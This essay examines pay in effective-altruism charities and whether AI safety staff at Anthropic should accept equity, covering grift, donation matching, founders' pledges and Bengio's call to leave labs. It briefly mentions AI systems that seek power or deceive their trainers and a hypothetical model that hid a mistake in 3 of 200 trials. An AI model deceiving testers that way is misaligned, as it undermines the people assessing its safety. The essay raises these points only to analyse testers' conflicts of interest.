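Schubert wanted employers to test for the relevant traits directly, for example by asking whether candidates would switch to a different cause if the evidence favoured it. Özden admitted that he had been equating acceptance of lower pay with commitment to effective altruism, and moved towards Schubert's view. He still doubted that an interviewer could distinguish a candidate who deserved seven out of ten for altruism from one who deserved eight. Another commenter added that applicants can recite the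 movement's ideas more easily as those ideas become better known. Accepting a pay cut is harder to fake than an interview answer, so it could be useful additional evidence even if it reveals little by itself. Whether that evidence is worth having depends on how many good candidates the lower salary keeps away.

Modest salaries can also reassure donors. One LessWrong commenter was nervous about charities that pay fully competitive wages, because staff who could clearly earn more elsewhere have less reason to mislead donors about the value of their work. The commenter gave this only about 2% weight in their decisions. Someone who had worked at the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, replied that it had paid much less than the private sector for essentially that reason. That person still recommended more competitive pay for a grant-making fund that had struggled for years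 to hire enough people.

A high salary may also put off some of the most committed candidates. If a job pays very well, they may assume that someone good will fill it anyway and that they would make more difference elsewhere. One commenter said that, for this reason, they sometimes preferred a newer organisation that could not pay as much. Another replied that an employer may be offering a high salary because it cannot find anyone.

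### Easy money and insincere applicants

Özden was worried about people who care somewhat less than their colleagues. Ben Kuhn, a technology executive, argued in May 2022 that the greatest danger of free spending was grift, meaning that people who do not care at all would profess the movement's values to get its money.

Kuhn expected grifters to do more harm than taking money, because they also compete for power. If they only took half the money, he wrote, the movement would be half as effective, which he did not consider a disaster. His model came from *Moral Mazes*, a study of corporate managers by the sociologist Robert Jackall. Managers who put their own careers first tend to overtake those who put the organisation first. They then have reason to keep bad news from their superiors and to push out honest colleagues, whose behaviour is harder for them to predict. Honest people find such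 places unpleasant and leave. Without countermeasures, Kuhn thought, the share of grift would settle closer to 100% than to 50%.

Kuhn is right that the problem can compound, but only if insincere people advance faster than sincere ones. Suppose 10% of people are insincere, and in each round of hiring and promotion they are 1.5 times as likely to advance as sincere people. The ratio of insincere to sincere people then grows by a factor of 1.5 every round, so the insincere share reaches 46% after five rounds and more than 85% after ten. If employers and funders catch enough insincere people to make them only 0.8 times as likely to advance, their share instead falls to about 1% after ten rounds.

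His critics thought they would not. One pointed out that FTX's fund, Open Philanthropy and other funders had rejected many sincere applicants, and that anyone who wanted a second grant would have to show results. When another commenter asked for an AI safety organisation that had lost funding because of poor results, the only public example offered was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. A third critic thought a determined swindler would make more money elsewhere. Others agreed with much of the warning but rejected Kuhn's division of people into grifters and altruists. Someone may start out honest, have a project fail, and discover that slightly misrepresenting the results still makes it look successful.

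Kuhn had little evidence. He had heard second-hand of people who said that a few of the right words would get you free things, and had met one grantee who admitted that the case for their grant was weak by the donor's standards. He could recall the movement expelling only one grifter, after a great deal of work to establish the facts. He still thought more funding was probably very good overall. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* quotes a similar warning from April 2022, which described a $50,000 scholarship with no conditions and online groups that shared ways to game grant applications.

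These cases involved grants and scholarships. A salaried employee normally has to pass interviews and then work under a manager who can see what they do. Lower salaries would therefore do little to prevent most of the abuses that Kuhn and others described, and closer checks on grants would do more. One commenter preferred the approach of the EA Hotel in Blackpool, which accepted many applicants but gave them little beyond a room and vegan food. That might attract idle people but would not interest ambitious ones, and guests who live together soon learn who is sincere.

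The worry has returned with Anthropic's wealth. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026), all seven of the company's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Abraham Rowe, in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026), wrote that the mood reminded him of the months before FTX failed, when he drafted but never published a warning about the movement's political spending. He did not suspect Anthropic of fraud. But he had been offered jobs that paid "vastly more money than I need" and had no clear benefit for the world, while he was leaving his own job to found a small charity. He felt that people around him thought this was a mistake, and he was disturbed to find the better-paid jobs tempting. He had long been committed to the movement, so his account suggests that the worry applies to sincere people as much as to impostors.

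Expected donations can also tempt established charities to misrepresent their work. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* (2026), by someone who works with animal welfare donors, describes groups that present a chicken welfare project as climate work because the donor cares about the climate. It recommends that donors give through specialist funds, which can check such claims. One commenter agreed that this would greatly reduce grift but expected it to reduce experimentation too, because there are few funds and their managers tend to think alike.

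### How spending looks, and whom it rewards

George Rosenfeld raised two other concerns in April 2022, when organisations were paying for students' flights, dinners and weekend retreats. He thought most of this spending was probably justified, but he was answering more complaints about it than about the movement's ideas, including some from committed members. A charity that flies privileged students to a conference looks wasteful and self-serving to outsiders, and one funder's conspicuous mistake could embarrass everyone.

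Several people replied that frugality can look just as bad. When one of them first encountered the movement, he was put off by its reluctance to spend money even where the likely benefits far exceeded the costs. It suggested to him that members cared more about appearing altruistic than about results. A recruiter reported that candidates more often asked why such important work did not pay far above the market rate than why it paid so much.

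An organiser of a Harvard retreat reported that the 18 people who completed the feedback form rated how uncomfortable the spending had made them on a scale from 1 to 10. The mean was 3.1, the median was 3 and the most common answer was 1. Nobody mentioned money when asked in general terms about the retreat or how to improve the next one, and several wanted additions that would have cost more. The person who gave the highest discomfort rating, a 9, also gave a 9 when asked whether the retreat had made them want to be part of the movement, so they may have read the scale backwards.

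The organiser acknowledged that everyone in the sample had accepted a free trip. Rosenfeld was most concerned about people the spending drove away, who would not have been there to fill in the form. The survey is decent evidence that the retreat did not alienate its guests, but it doesn't show how the spending looked to anyone else. Salaries are also more visible than retreats, because anyone can look up what an American charity pays its leaders, while few outsiders hear about a student weekend.

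Rosenfeld also feared that money would discourage people from questioning the movement's ideas. He imagined a first-year student who reads a free book and then learns that starting a university group can bring paid work, flights to conferences and generous expenses. He questioned how hard that student would look for flaws in the case for prioritising the distant future. He had met several organisers who were unconvinced by that case but followed the funding anyway. Psychologists have found that people tend to reach conclusions that suit their interests, and he thought this especially dangerous in a field where results take a long time to appear. Much would then depend on the judgement of a few grant-makers, whom their grantees might not want to contradict.

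Among salaried staff, the danger depends less on how much someone earns than on what they would earn if they left. An engineer who gave up $400,000 for $178,000 could get a large raise by leaving if they decided the work was pointless. But a graduate whose best offer outside the movement is half their current salary has a strong financial reason to keep believing in it. Özden had met a fair number of early-career people in Britain for whom a job in the movement was close to their best-paid option. For people in that position, his limit of 120% of the market rate makes more sense than his limit of $150,000.

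Rosenfeld suggested that groups publish estimates of what their main programmes cost and achieve, book cheaper hotels and earlier flights, and tell grantees plainly that they are free to disagree with the funder. He did not propose general cuts. A critic of his post replied that nobody had measured how common the problem was, and that repeating a handful of casual complaints could create the bad image Rosenfeld feared.

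### Employers who bid against each other

*Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* distinguishes what a person could earn in the general job market from how much good they could do in a particular role. A philosopher or a student organiser may have few well-paid job offers and still be extremely valuable to a charity, so rival charities have plenty of room to outbid each other. On this argument, even market pay can be too much, because many candidates would accept less in return for a meaningful job among like-minded colleagues.

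Suppose an analyst would work for either of two charities for $80,000 a year. Her work is worth $300,000 a year to the first and $200,000 to the second. If both bid openly, the second gives up at $200,000 and the first hires her for slightly more. The first charity then pays about $120,000 a year more than she required, though she would have worked in the field anyway.

Defenders of competitive pay reply that the bidding sent the analyst to the charity where she would accomplish more. That is a real benefit, worth $100,000 a year in her case, but it depends on salaries reflecting the value of the work. If the more useful charity is new and has only $90,000 to spend, the other one hires her for slightly more and the field loses $100,000 worth of work a year. One commenter listed other reasons a job might pay well: the employer may manage its money badly, have internal problems that make hiring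 hard, or work on a cause that has rich donors.

People also disagreed about whether pay was above the market rate. Ian Liddell Grainger compared an office manager's job at a planned centre for the movement in New York, advertised at $85,000 to $100,000, with a typical salary in the city of about $55,000. The reply was that an office manager at Google earned $85,000, that setting up a new office is harder than running an established one, and that the movement had been short of operations staff for more than five years. Others said that most people in the movement could earn more outside it, and that many had taken pay cuts of well over 70%. Both sides may be right about different people, since the examples of generous pay mostly involve junior operations and research jobs, while the large pay cuts are more typical of people who could work in technology or finance.

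The proposed remedy was a common salary formula that either the funders or the charities would agree on. A lawyer who had worked on antitrust and AI safety warned that American courts would very likely treat such an agreement between employers as illegal, whether or not it had harmed anyone. Nonprofits are not exempt. The lawyer thought it might be less risky for a funder to cap salaries as a condition of its grants. Such a cap would give a few funders a great deal of control over charities that already depend on them.

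Even without such an agreement, published data can help an employer avoid overpaying. Kidd released his figures partly to encourage fair pay across the field, and MATS compared its salaries with commercial data on the wider job market. A charity that makes the same comparison can see whether it pays above the market rate, though it may still decide to outbid a rival.

### What else the money could buy

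Higher salaries leave less money for everything else, and raising existing staff to match a new hire's pay can cost more than the new hire's own salary, even when the gap in pay is fairly small. If an organisation with ten people on $100,000 hires an eleventh at $130,000 and pays everyone equally, the raises cost $300,000 a year, which brings the total cost of the hire to $430,000. The same money would pay for four new people at the old salary, with $30,000 left over.

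This can happen even if employees don't resent the newcomer. They could only guess at their employer's limit before, but now they know it will pay $130,000 for someone like them, and they can ask for the same. An employer can avoid some of the cost by giving the new hire a visibly different job, or by hiring outside the most expensive cities. One commenter from Eastern Europe estimated that $150,000 a year would pay for three leading professors there to work full time.

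Rosenfeld reckoned that a good health charity could save a life in the near term with every $5,000 that goes to uncertain long-term projects instead. By that measure, the $300,000 in raises could have saved 60 lives. The comparison applies to a donor who would otherwise give to global health. If a fund can spend only on AI safety, the raises instead take money from other research or policy work it would have supported.

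Higher salaries may partly pay for themselves, because staff who earn more may donate more, or may work better if they can afford childcare and a home closer to the office. But donating out of salary is inefficient, because the employee and the employer pay tax on the salary first. One American donor, whose family had given away $400,000 in a year, calculated that the family would have saved about $65,000 in tax if their employers had sent the money directly to charity.

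Özden accepted that a very high salary could sometimes be worth the cost. He imagined raising the pay of Open Philanthropy's chief executive from $400,000 (his guess) to $4 million. If the better-paid person allocated the organisation's grants of roughly $500 million a year 1% more effectively, the gain would be worth $5 million and the raise would cost $3.6 million. But he was uneasy about this kind of reasoning, because if a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction is worth an astronomical number of lives, the same argument can justify almost any salary for almost any job in the field. For most staff he favoured a sliding scale. Someone who could earn $200,000 in business might receive 60% of that, or $120,000, and the percentage would fall as market pay rose.

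A 2023 dispute over Redwood Research shows how hard it is to tell whether a nonprofit pays too much. An anonymous group of critics reported that a junior or mid-level research engineer there would earn $150,000 to $250,000, compared with $40,000 to $50,000 for an academic researcher in the San Francisco area and $200,000 to $500,000 at a for-profit lab. They said Redwood paid two to three times as much as academic labs, although their own figures imply three to six times. A commenter then explained that the academic figure was the standard rate for computer science doctoral students, who are also earning a degree. The for-profit figure is a better guide to what an engineer would give up to work at Redwood, and Redwood's salaries were modest by comparison.

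The critics were more concerned with what Redwood had produced for its money. It had received about $21 million, mostly from Open Philanthropy, and they did not think its research was 3.5 times as good as that of a Berkeley research centre with about $3 million a year. That ratio appears to include the third of Redwood's funding that was for a shared office it ran for other organisations. Without that money, Redwood had about $7 million a year for its own work, a little over twice the centre's budget. Even if it had employed 15 researchers at $250,000 each, their salaries would have come to $3.75 million a year, little more than half of that amount. The critics blamed much of the waste on expanding too early and on a lack of experienced machine learning researchers. They suggested, as one remedy, hiring a senior researcher for $200,000 to $300,000 a year.

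Some readers thought even the comparison with other AI organisations was too generous. The co-founder of a new foreign aid policy charity asked whether high salaries did so much to attract talent, and what it said about the movement's values if they did. Another reader ran clinics in rural Uganda that had employed 43 people and treated 50,000 patients in a year for $104,000. A research engineer at Redwood could earn more than twice the clinics' annual spending. The difference reflects local wages as well as priorities, and the clinics could not have hired machine learning engineers at those wages.

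A commenter who had moved from animal welfare to AI said that animal welfare groups paid their staff little and that some donors objected when the groups tried to pay more, while AI safety groups in the same movement seemed to face much less pressure over salaries. At least five people in animal welfare had complained to the commenter that funders treated their field unfairly. The commenter accepted that AI researchers have better outside offers and often already take large pay cuts.

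The disagreement is partly about what counts as an equal sacrifice. An engineer who leaves a $300,000 job and accepts a 70% cut still earns $90,000, while an animal welfare worker who could earn $50,000 and accepts a 25% cut earns $37,500. The engineer has given up a much larger share of income but still lives far more comfortably. A funder that wants to recruit both will have to pay the engineer more, and the animal welfare worker may reasonably see this as a reward for having had better options.

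## The case for taking a lab's salary and shares

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher with a doctorate from Oxford, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about how advanced AI might seek power or deceive the people who train it. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic decide what values and character its AI model, Claude, should have. He explained the move in a post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, and answered at length when a reader asked why he was willing to accept shares as well as a salary.

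Carlsmith thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the technology AI labs are building will destroy humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in this. In a wiser world, he wrote, nobody would let any company build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with today's knowledge of how to make it safe. The only viable justification he sees for trying is that someone else would otherwise do it.

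### Work that exists only at a lab

Carlsmith joined Anthropic mainly to work on the document that describes how Claude should behave, which the company uses in training. He thought that writing such a document for systems that may become more capable than its authors was an unprecedented philosophical problem, and that his background suited him to it. Outsiders can publish suggestions, but the company's staff decide what goes in. After years of writing about the labs from a distance, he also expected to learn a lot from working in one.

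He took seriously the objection that most of the danger comes from systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions would not help much. It may be easy to write a rule against taking over the world but very hard to build a system that follows it. He still thought the work was worth trying.

He also believed that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier lab can study alarming behaviour in the most capable models and publish what it finds, adopt safety practices that other companies copy, and support regulation with unusual credibility. He weighed these benefits against the lab's contribution to a race that leaves everyone less time to be careful. But he was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing good things that would badly hurt its business. This is a large reservation, because the most valuable thing a lab could do for safety might be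 to delay or withhold a profitable model.

Carlsmith's decision did not depend on this verdict. He knew people who did valuable safety work at institutions he thought more likely to be harmful, and he believed they were right to stay. He had also discussed opposing the labs from outside, for example by campaigning for an international treaty, though one critic complained that he had ignored this option. He supported a global halt to superintelligence until people understand how to build it safely, but a halt mainly gives people time for safety research, which somebody still has to do. He also thought that a lab's own evidence of danger could make restraint more likely.

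Carlsmith conceded that joining Anthropic had several drawbacks. The company already employs so many safety researchers that they may come to think alike, hesitate to criticise it, or leave other employers short of talent, and he accepted that he would make this worse. He might change his views for bad reasons under the influence of his new colleagues, and outsiders might take his move as an endorsement. Under his agreement with Anthropic, he needed its approval to publish about his work there, but could otherwise write freely as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. If he could not write as much as he wanted, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

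### Why he accepted the shares

All of these reasons would apply equally to someone paid only in cash. The reader who questioned Carlsmith thought that, as a basic precaution, a person in his role should not stand to lose a fortune if his work suggested that a model was unsafe.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. Shares could bias his judgement of how dangerous a model was. They could also sway the decisions of someone who judged the danger correctly, because the best decision for a shareholder may not be the best one for the world. He thought the problem was worst among a lab's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. He wrote that refusing equity would solve much of the problem, although an employee paid in cash may also keep quiet to protect a salary. Another reader estimated that Anthropic was then offering mid-level engineers and researchers about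 $550,000 a year.

The sum was too large to turn down casually. He could give some of it away, and he guessed that many effective altruists should be glad that various Anthropic employees had accepted their shares, depending on how much they eventually donate and to whom. He also wanted security, the freedom to choose his next job and pay for his own projects, and the means to help his family and perhaps raise children. Some of these would help him do good, but he acknowledged that he was also weighing what he wanted for himself.

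Money can make an employee more independent, since someone with ten years of living expenses in the bank can afford to resign or displease the boss. But unvested shares can reduce that independence by giving the employee a reason to stay. Carlsmith intended to keep his spending and commitments low enough to remain comfortable if he left Anthropic or if its shares lost their value. This would keep him from needing the money, but he might still want it.

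He planned to accept the equity for now and keep thinking about it, discussing it with colleagues and friends as he got to know the job. He would sell the shares or give them up if his view of the balance changed or he gained more influence over the company. He noted that he would have a conflict of interest even before anything vested, because he would be expecting the shares. He was also unsure what general rule he would favour, such as paying all safety staff in cash.

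The problem with this plan is that he will reconsider the shares while he holds them or is waiting for them. Changing his mind has also become more expensive. Before the funding talks that Fortune (2026) reported in January, investors had valued Anthropic at $183 billion. At the November offer price, it was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it had not yet issued. Even allowing for the new shares issued in between, anyone giving up a grant from late 2025 would now lose several times as much as on the day they joined.

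### Shares compared with friends and status

Another Anthropic employee, who has pledged half of his equity to charity, defended holding shares more bluntly. He thought they had little effect on his decisions and that the good he could do with the money was worth the risk. He could not remember ever thinking about his shares when he argued inside the company for something that would lose it business. If their value did influence his decisions, he added, he would put much more effort into reducing his taxes.

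He did not claim to be unbiased. He thought he was under far more pressure from his friends, his secure and prestigious job, the pleasure of knowing things that outsiders do not, and his reluctance to hurt people's feelings. He guessed that even whether people lived in Berkeley or San Francisco had at least ten times as much effect on how they thought about these questions.

One commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so the employee's never thinking about his shares was poor evidence that they had no effect on him. The employee agreed that this was a real risk and that readers were entitled to doubt him, but he remained confident that he was unaffected. His remark about taxes is not proof either, because people can neglect their tax planning and still find it unpleasant to conclude that their company should stop selling its best product.

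A second commenter was willing to believe that friends and colleagues distort judgement more than equity does, but still thought that a person who faces a strong social bias should refuse the shares and also plan how to resist the social bias. This seems right, because a larger bias does not make a smaller one harmless. But if equity is the smaller bias, that affects how much an employee should sacrifice to remove it, especially if the money would otherwise go to good causes.

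The employee expected his colleagues to donate far more than he ever could, and to much the same causes. He argued that he therefore already had about 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to prosper as he would have with his own shares, so giving them up would hardly change that. If he is right, refusing equity does little to correct this particular bias, but the bias is also much more widespread than the critics supposed. It would extend to people who have never worked at a lab but hope that its employees will fund their field.

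### Being in the same boat

Some readers cared less about whether shares distorted Carlsmith's judgement than about whether other people could trust it. One said it mattered more for Carlsmith to refuse equity than for the other employee, because Carlsmith was more likely to end up in a role where the public needed to see that he had no financial stake. The employee agreed that this argument was stronger for Carlsmith than for himself. He had considered irrevocably committing all his own shares to charity, mainly so that Anthropic would have at least one person whom nobody could suspect of this bias in a crisis.

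But holding shares can also make a person more convincing. If someone calls for a delay that would lose them money, the call is a costly signal that they believe the danger is real. Another commenter doubted that this would work on the public, who struggle to tell what is in a company's interest. Many people already believe that labs warn of human extinction because it is good for business. Inside the company, though, a shareholder could tell colleagues that caution would hurt them all equally but was still right, while someone with no shares would be asking them to accept a loss without facing it too.

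This argument is plausible for decisions that depend on winning over much of the staff, such as whether to stop training a model. It matters less for technical judgements about whether the model is dangerous, where colleagues mainly need to trust the evidence. The argument also assumes that the shareholder still wants to call for caution after years of holding the shares. It doesn't require a large stake, since an employee who kept a tenth of a typical grant and gave away the rest would still lose money alongside everyone else.

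### How the donation match works

Many of those who defend taking equity see the main benefit as being able to give it away. Anthropic adds to these gifts by matching them. According to a LessWrong summary by an employee who has helped colleagues plan their giving, relatively early employees can pledge up to half of their equity, and the company gives three shares for each one pledged. Later employees can pledge up to a quarter, and the company gives one share for each. The more generous terms apparently applied to people who joined before 2025. For every 100 shares an employee receives, the largest matched pledge would give charities a total of 200 shares under the earlier terms and 50 under the later ones.

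| | Early employee | Later employee |
|---|---|---|
| Employee pledges | 50 shares | 25 shares |
| Anthropic adds | 150 shares | 25 shares |
| Charities receive | 200 shares | 50 shares |
| Employee keeps | 50 shares | 75 shares |

The donation argument is therefore much stronger for someone who joined in 2022 than for someone who joins now. An early employee can send charities twice the value of the grant and still keep half the grant, while a later employee who pledges the maximum sends them half the grant's value and keeps three-quarters. Carlsmith started in November 2025, so he presumably falls under the later terms.

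When an employee refuses shares, the company issues fewer of them and the other shareholders own a slightly larger part of it, so no money is freed for charity. If the employee accepts the shares and donates them, wealth moves from the other shareholders to good causes, and the company's donation match moves more. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg brought this cost to investors' attention before the listing.

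*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation match. It cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock and that Anthropic will add roughly $53 billion. The company would therefore give about $2.30 for each dollar from an employee, which implies that around two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the three-to-one match. The combined $76 billion is about an eighth of what Americans gave to charity in 2025.

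Employees' options and awards were worth about $270 billion at the estimate's share price of $95, so employees had pledged less than a tenth of their stake in the company through this scheme. Some will give more without a match, and the employee who pledged half of his shares may have been typical of those who discuss the subject on LessWrong. Still, holders have not yet pledged most of the equity that Anthropic has granted them.

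Employees who do pledge can bind themselves legally. Many use a donor-advised fund, an account run by a charity. The donor permanently gives up ownership of the shares, normally receives a tax deduction straight away, and later recommends which organisations should get the money. American law does not require these funds to pay out anything in a given year, so the donor has no deadline for passing the money on. One employee had made a binding pledge of half his equity and expected to donate most of the rest, but had not yet had a chance to sell any.

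Delay matters to people who think a catastrophe could be close, because, as one commenter pointed out, a philanthropist's money is no use if the world ends before it is spent. Another commenter was disappointed that employees seemed to have done nothing interesting with the money from an earlier share sale. The employee who explained the match replied that some very substantial plans were under way but confidential. He believed many colleagues had used their proceeds to exercise more stock options so that they could donate much more later if the price rose. The price has since risen a great deal, so the choice has paid off so far, but it also gave them a larger financial stake in Anthropic's success.

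Pledging early has other disadvantages. The employee who gave up half of his shares now suspects that this was a mistake, because the pledge can only benefit charities, while political donations might do more good. A pledge also doesn't remove the donor's interest in the share price. With a three-to-one match, the causes the donor cares about lose four dollars whenever a pledged share loses one.

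### The founders' promise of 80%

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged a larger share of their wealth, 80%, but with fewer guarantees. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, set out the pledge in an essay in January 2026. Forbes then estimated that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion, which made the pledge worth roughly $21 billion. At the offer price in November's listing, the pledge was worth $112 billion, and a founder who keeps it in full will have about $4 billion left.

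Anthropic repeated its founders' 80% giving pledges in its prospectus, but described them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided the size, timing or recipients of their gifts. Possible routes include private foundations, donor-advised funds and direct gifts to charities, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

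A public promise still puts some pressure on the people who make it, and breaking this one would be embarrassing. But one sceptic on the EA Forum thought that people rarely keep such pledges, and gave a 50% chance that Amodei would report less than $1 billion in donations before June 2027. That will be a poor test of his sincerity because of the lock-up, which Canelakes reports may stop the founders from disposing of most of their shares until November 2027, with a portion released around May. Even so, the Associated Press reports that, according to the US Treasury Secretary, one founder will donate within weeks to a government savings programme for children.

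Another reason to keep shares has been control of the company. In *All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies*, Adam Scholl asked Holden Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president, whether he worried about how much he stood to lose from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky answered that Amodei did not plan to sell all of her equity, that this was her decision, and that the shares carried important voting rights. A founder who thinks the company is safer under its present leaders could reasonably refuse to give up votes.

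That argument has become much weaker since the listing. Each founder keeps a say in how their controlling special share votes as long as they retain 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the offering. They could give away 98%, more than they pledged, without losing that influence. Donations also don't necessarily pass votes to charities. Anthropic makes its matching gifts in non-voting stock, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports two agreements that permanently let Dario Amodei vote the shares of charitable shareholders. Ordinary employees get little influence from their special voting stock, and they lose it if they join a competitor.

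Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have gone further than the founders. Their spokesperson told the *New York Times* that they moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not personally profit from it. They can no longer decide to keep the money, though the causes they support still gain when Anthropic's shares rise.

### Deciding in advance when to quit

A person can also accept the shares and try to limit their influence on later decisions. One Anthropic employee wrote down what would make him resign, partly before he joined and partly as new issues arose. Some of his conditions were fixed and others left room for judgement. He also committed not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet.

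He shared only part of the list. He would quit if he concluded that Anthropic was bad for the world overall, or if he lost trust in the integrity of its leaders. He would also quit if the company abolished the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safety measures it requires as its models become more capable, and he would leave if the company seriously or wilfully broke that policy or misled the public about it.

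Such a list helps because its author wrote at least part of it before he had much to lose. It is also more demanding than Carlsmith's plan to keep thinking, because an employee who crosses one of his own fixed lines has to explain to himself why he is still there. But colleagues and outsiders cannot hold him to conditions they have not seen. Excluding pledged donations is also harder than excluding pay, because someone who believes his gifts will save many lives has to ignore what may look to him like an excellent moral reason to stay.

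Other commenters doubted that some of the conditions would ever apply. One pointed out that Anthropic had already revised the Responsible Scaling Policy, and argued that if its leaders can change the policy whenever it becomes too burdensome, they never need to break it. The employee would then have only his general opinion of the company to go on. The commenter asked for an example of a violation that would not just be a case of untrustworthy leadership. Another argued that the trust, which the employee valued as a safeguard, had strong formal powers but seemed to use them very little. The employee replied that the trustees' right to choose most of the board was real, that they saw safety reports before the company released a model, and that a safeguard does not need to manage the company day to day.

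Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, described in a 2025 interview how he would decide whether to stop if he ran a lab. He would want no part in building a system that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he only suspected that a system was dangerous, his answer would depend on what a pause could achieve, such as persuading governments to act or other labs to stop, which he called an inherently difficult political judgement. An employee can write a rule for the first situation years ahead, but would have to decide what to do in the second at the time, while still holding shares in the lab.

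## The case against holding shares in a lab whose safety you judge

Accountants who audit a company are not allowed to own its shares, because an unfavourable audit would then cost them money. The reader who challenged Carlsmith wanted a similar precaution for people who judge whether a lab's models are safe.

Another commenter thought that something had gone badly wrong with anyone who cared more about money than about human survival. The reply was that nobody is likely to face such a clear choice, because people are still so poor at measuring the risk from AI that it will rarely be obvious that survival is at stake or that a particular action would help. Even honourable people tend to rationalise when the facts are this unclear, which is why societies generally prefer powerful people not to have extreme conflicts of interest.

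Suppose a tester who holds shares in a lab finds that its new model hid a mistake in 3 of 200 trials. This could be an early sign of deception or a flaw in the test. The tester could ask for another three weeks to find out, or mention the result in a report and recommend release. A sensible person could defend either choice, so the tester may never notice if the shares make them lean towards release.

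### Biased belief and plain conflict

Carlsmith worries that shares could create both bias and a plain conflict of interest. In this example, a biased tester would sincerely conclude that the test was flawed, while a tester with a plain conflict of interest would think the model is deceptive but recommend release anyway, because a delay would be expensive.

Good character protects much better against knowingly putting money before safety than against bias. Someone who would never knowingly approve a dangerous model can still talk themselves into believing it is safe. An outside reviewer can often catch a biased reading by looking at the same 200 trials, but is less help if the tester left the three awkward ones out of the report. Giving up the shares removes the financial motive in both cases, so nobody has to work out which problem a particular employee has.

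### What a fall in the share price would cost

A hypothetical early employee holds $44 million in Anthropic shares, roughly the mean that Fore reported for all staff at the offer price, and has pledged half to charity. The company matches the pledge three to one and, as Canelakes explains, pays the match in shares, so the value of the match moves with the share price. The employee keeps $22 million. Charities are due the pledged $22 million and another $66 million from the company, or $88 million in all. If a safety decision cuts the share price by 10%, the employee loses $2.2 million and the charities lose $8.8 million.

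More generally, let *S* be the value of the shares, *p* the fraction pledged, *m* the number of shares the company adds for each one pledged, and *d* the fraction by which the price falls. The employee loses (1 − *p*)*Sd* and the charities lose *p*(1 + *m*)*Sd*. The table compares three employees who each start with $44 million.

| | Employee loses | Charities lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $4.4 million | $0 | $4.4 million |
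| Later terms: a quarter pledged, 1:1 match | $3.3 million | $2.2 million | $5.5 million |
| Early terms: half pledged, 3:1 match | $2.2 million | $8.8 million | $11.0 million |

The early employee's pledge halves their personal loss but makes two and a half times as much money depend on the share price. Whether this strengthens or weakens the incentive depends on how much the employee cares about the donations. Suppose a dollar for charity matters *v* times as much to the employee as a dollar of their own. The fall in the share price then feels like a loss of $4.4 million without the pledge, and of $2.2 million plus *v* times $8.8 million with it. The pledge therefore weakens the incentive only if *v* is below a quarter.

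But someone with a *v* below a quarter has little reason to pledge. Each pledged dollar sends four dollars to charity, so, leaving tax aside, the pledge appeals to people who value a charity's dollar at least a quarter as much as their own. The pledge makes a fall in the share price more painful for these people. They presumably also care more than most about preventing a catastrophe, and anyone who clearly saw a serious danger would not ignore it to protect $8.8 million in donations. For them, the pledge is therefore more likely to cause bias than plain conflict.

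A fall of 10% is not unusual. Anthropic's shares lost almost that much in their second and third days of trading, according to Canelakes. One assessor's objection would also rarely settle a decision. If it raised the chance of a costly delay by five percentage points, the early employee's expected loss would be $110,000, or about six weeks' pay for a researcher on $1 million a year. The incentive is much larger when a lab is deciding whether to stop developing its most advanced models. If stopping cut the share price by 80%, the same employee would lose $17.6 million and the charities $70.4 million.

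### Independence that outsiders can see

An employee who says their shares don't affect their judgement may be right, but outsiders can only check whether the employee holds shares. Holding none makes the employee's independence visible, which can matter even if they would have reached the same conclusion with shares.

Critics of the labs suspect shareholders of playing down the danger, though some cynics think they exaggerate it. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) responded to commentators who thought that AI companies talk about human extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to get smaller competitors banned. He first argued that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly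 permanent disaster at 10% or higher.

A survey can show that concern about AI in general does not depend on owning shares, but not whether a particular unreleased model is dangerous. Only the lab's employees and a few invited testers have examined that model, so the public has to rely on people with a financial stake for the judgements it is least able to check.

Anthropic requires the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust to have no financial stake in the company, but the employees whose work goes into the trustees' safety reports can hold shares. The trustees' independence is less of a safeguard if everyone who supplies their evidence has a stake.

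### Bengio's call to leave

An assessor who refuses shares still works for a company with shareholders. The assessor's managers may want to release a model quickly even if the assessor does not, so some critics conclude that people who care about safety should not work at a frontier lab at all.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) made this argument to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. He said he was not judging those who stay, and accepted that they have real reasons to, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. The chief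 executives warn about the danger but keep racing, under pressure from shareholders, profits and rivals. He also doubted that governments would regulate the companies in time.

Bengio wrote that he had fallen into motivated reasoning himself. For years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and he changed his mind only after ChatGPT appeared. By his account, love of the work misled him, not a financial stake. That supports the Anthropic employee who thought shares were a minor source of bias compared with friends and status. It also suggests that a researcher who refuses equity but stays at the lab would still face the pressure Bengio found hardest to resist.

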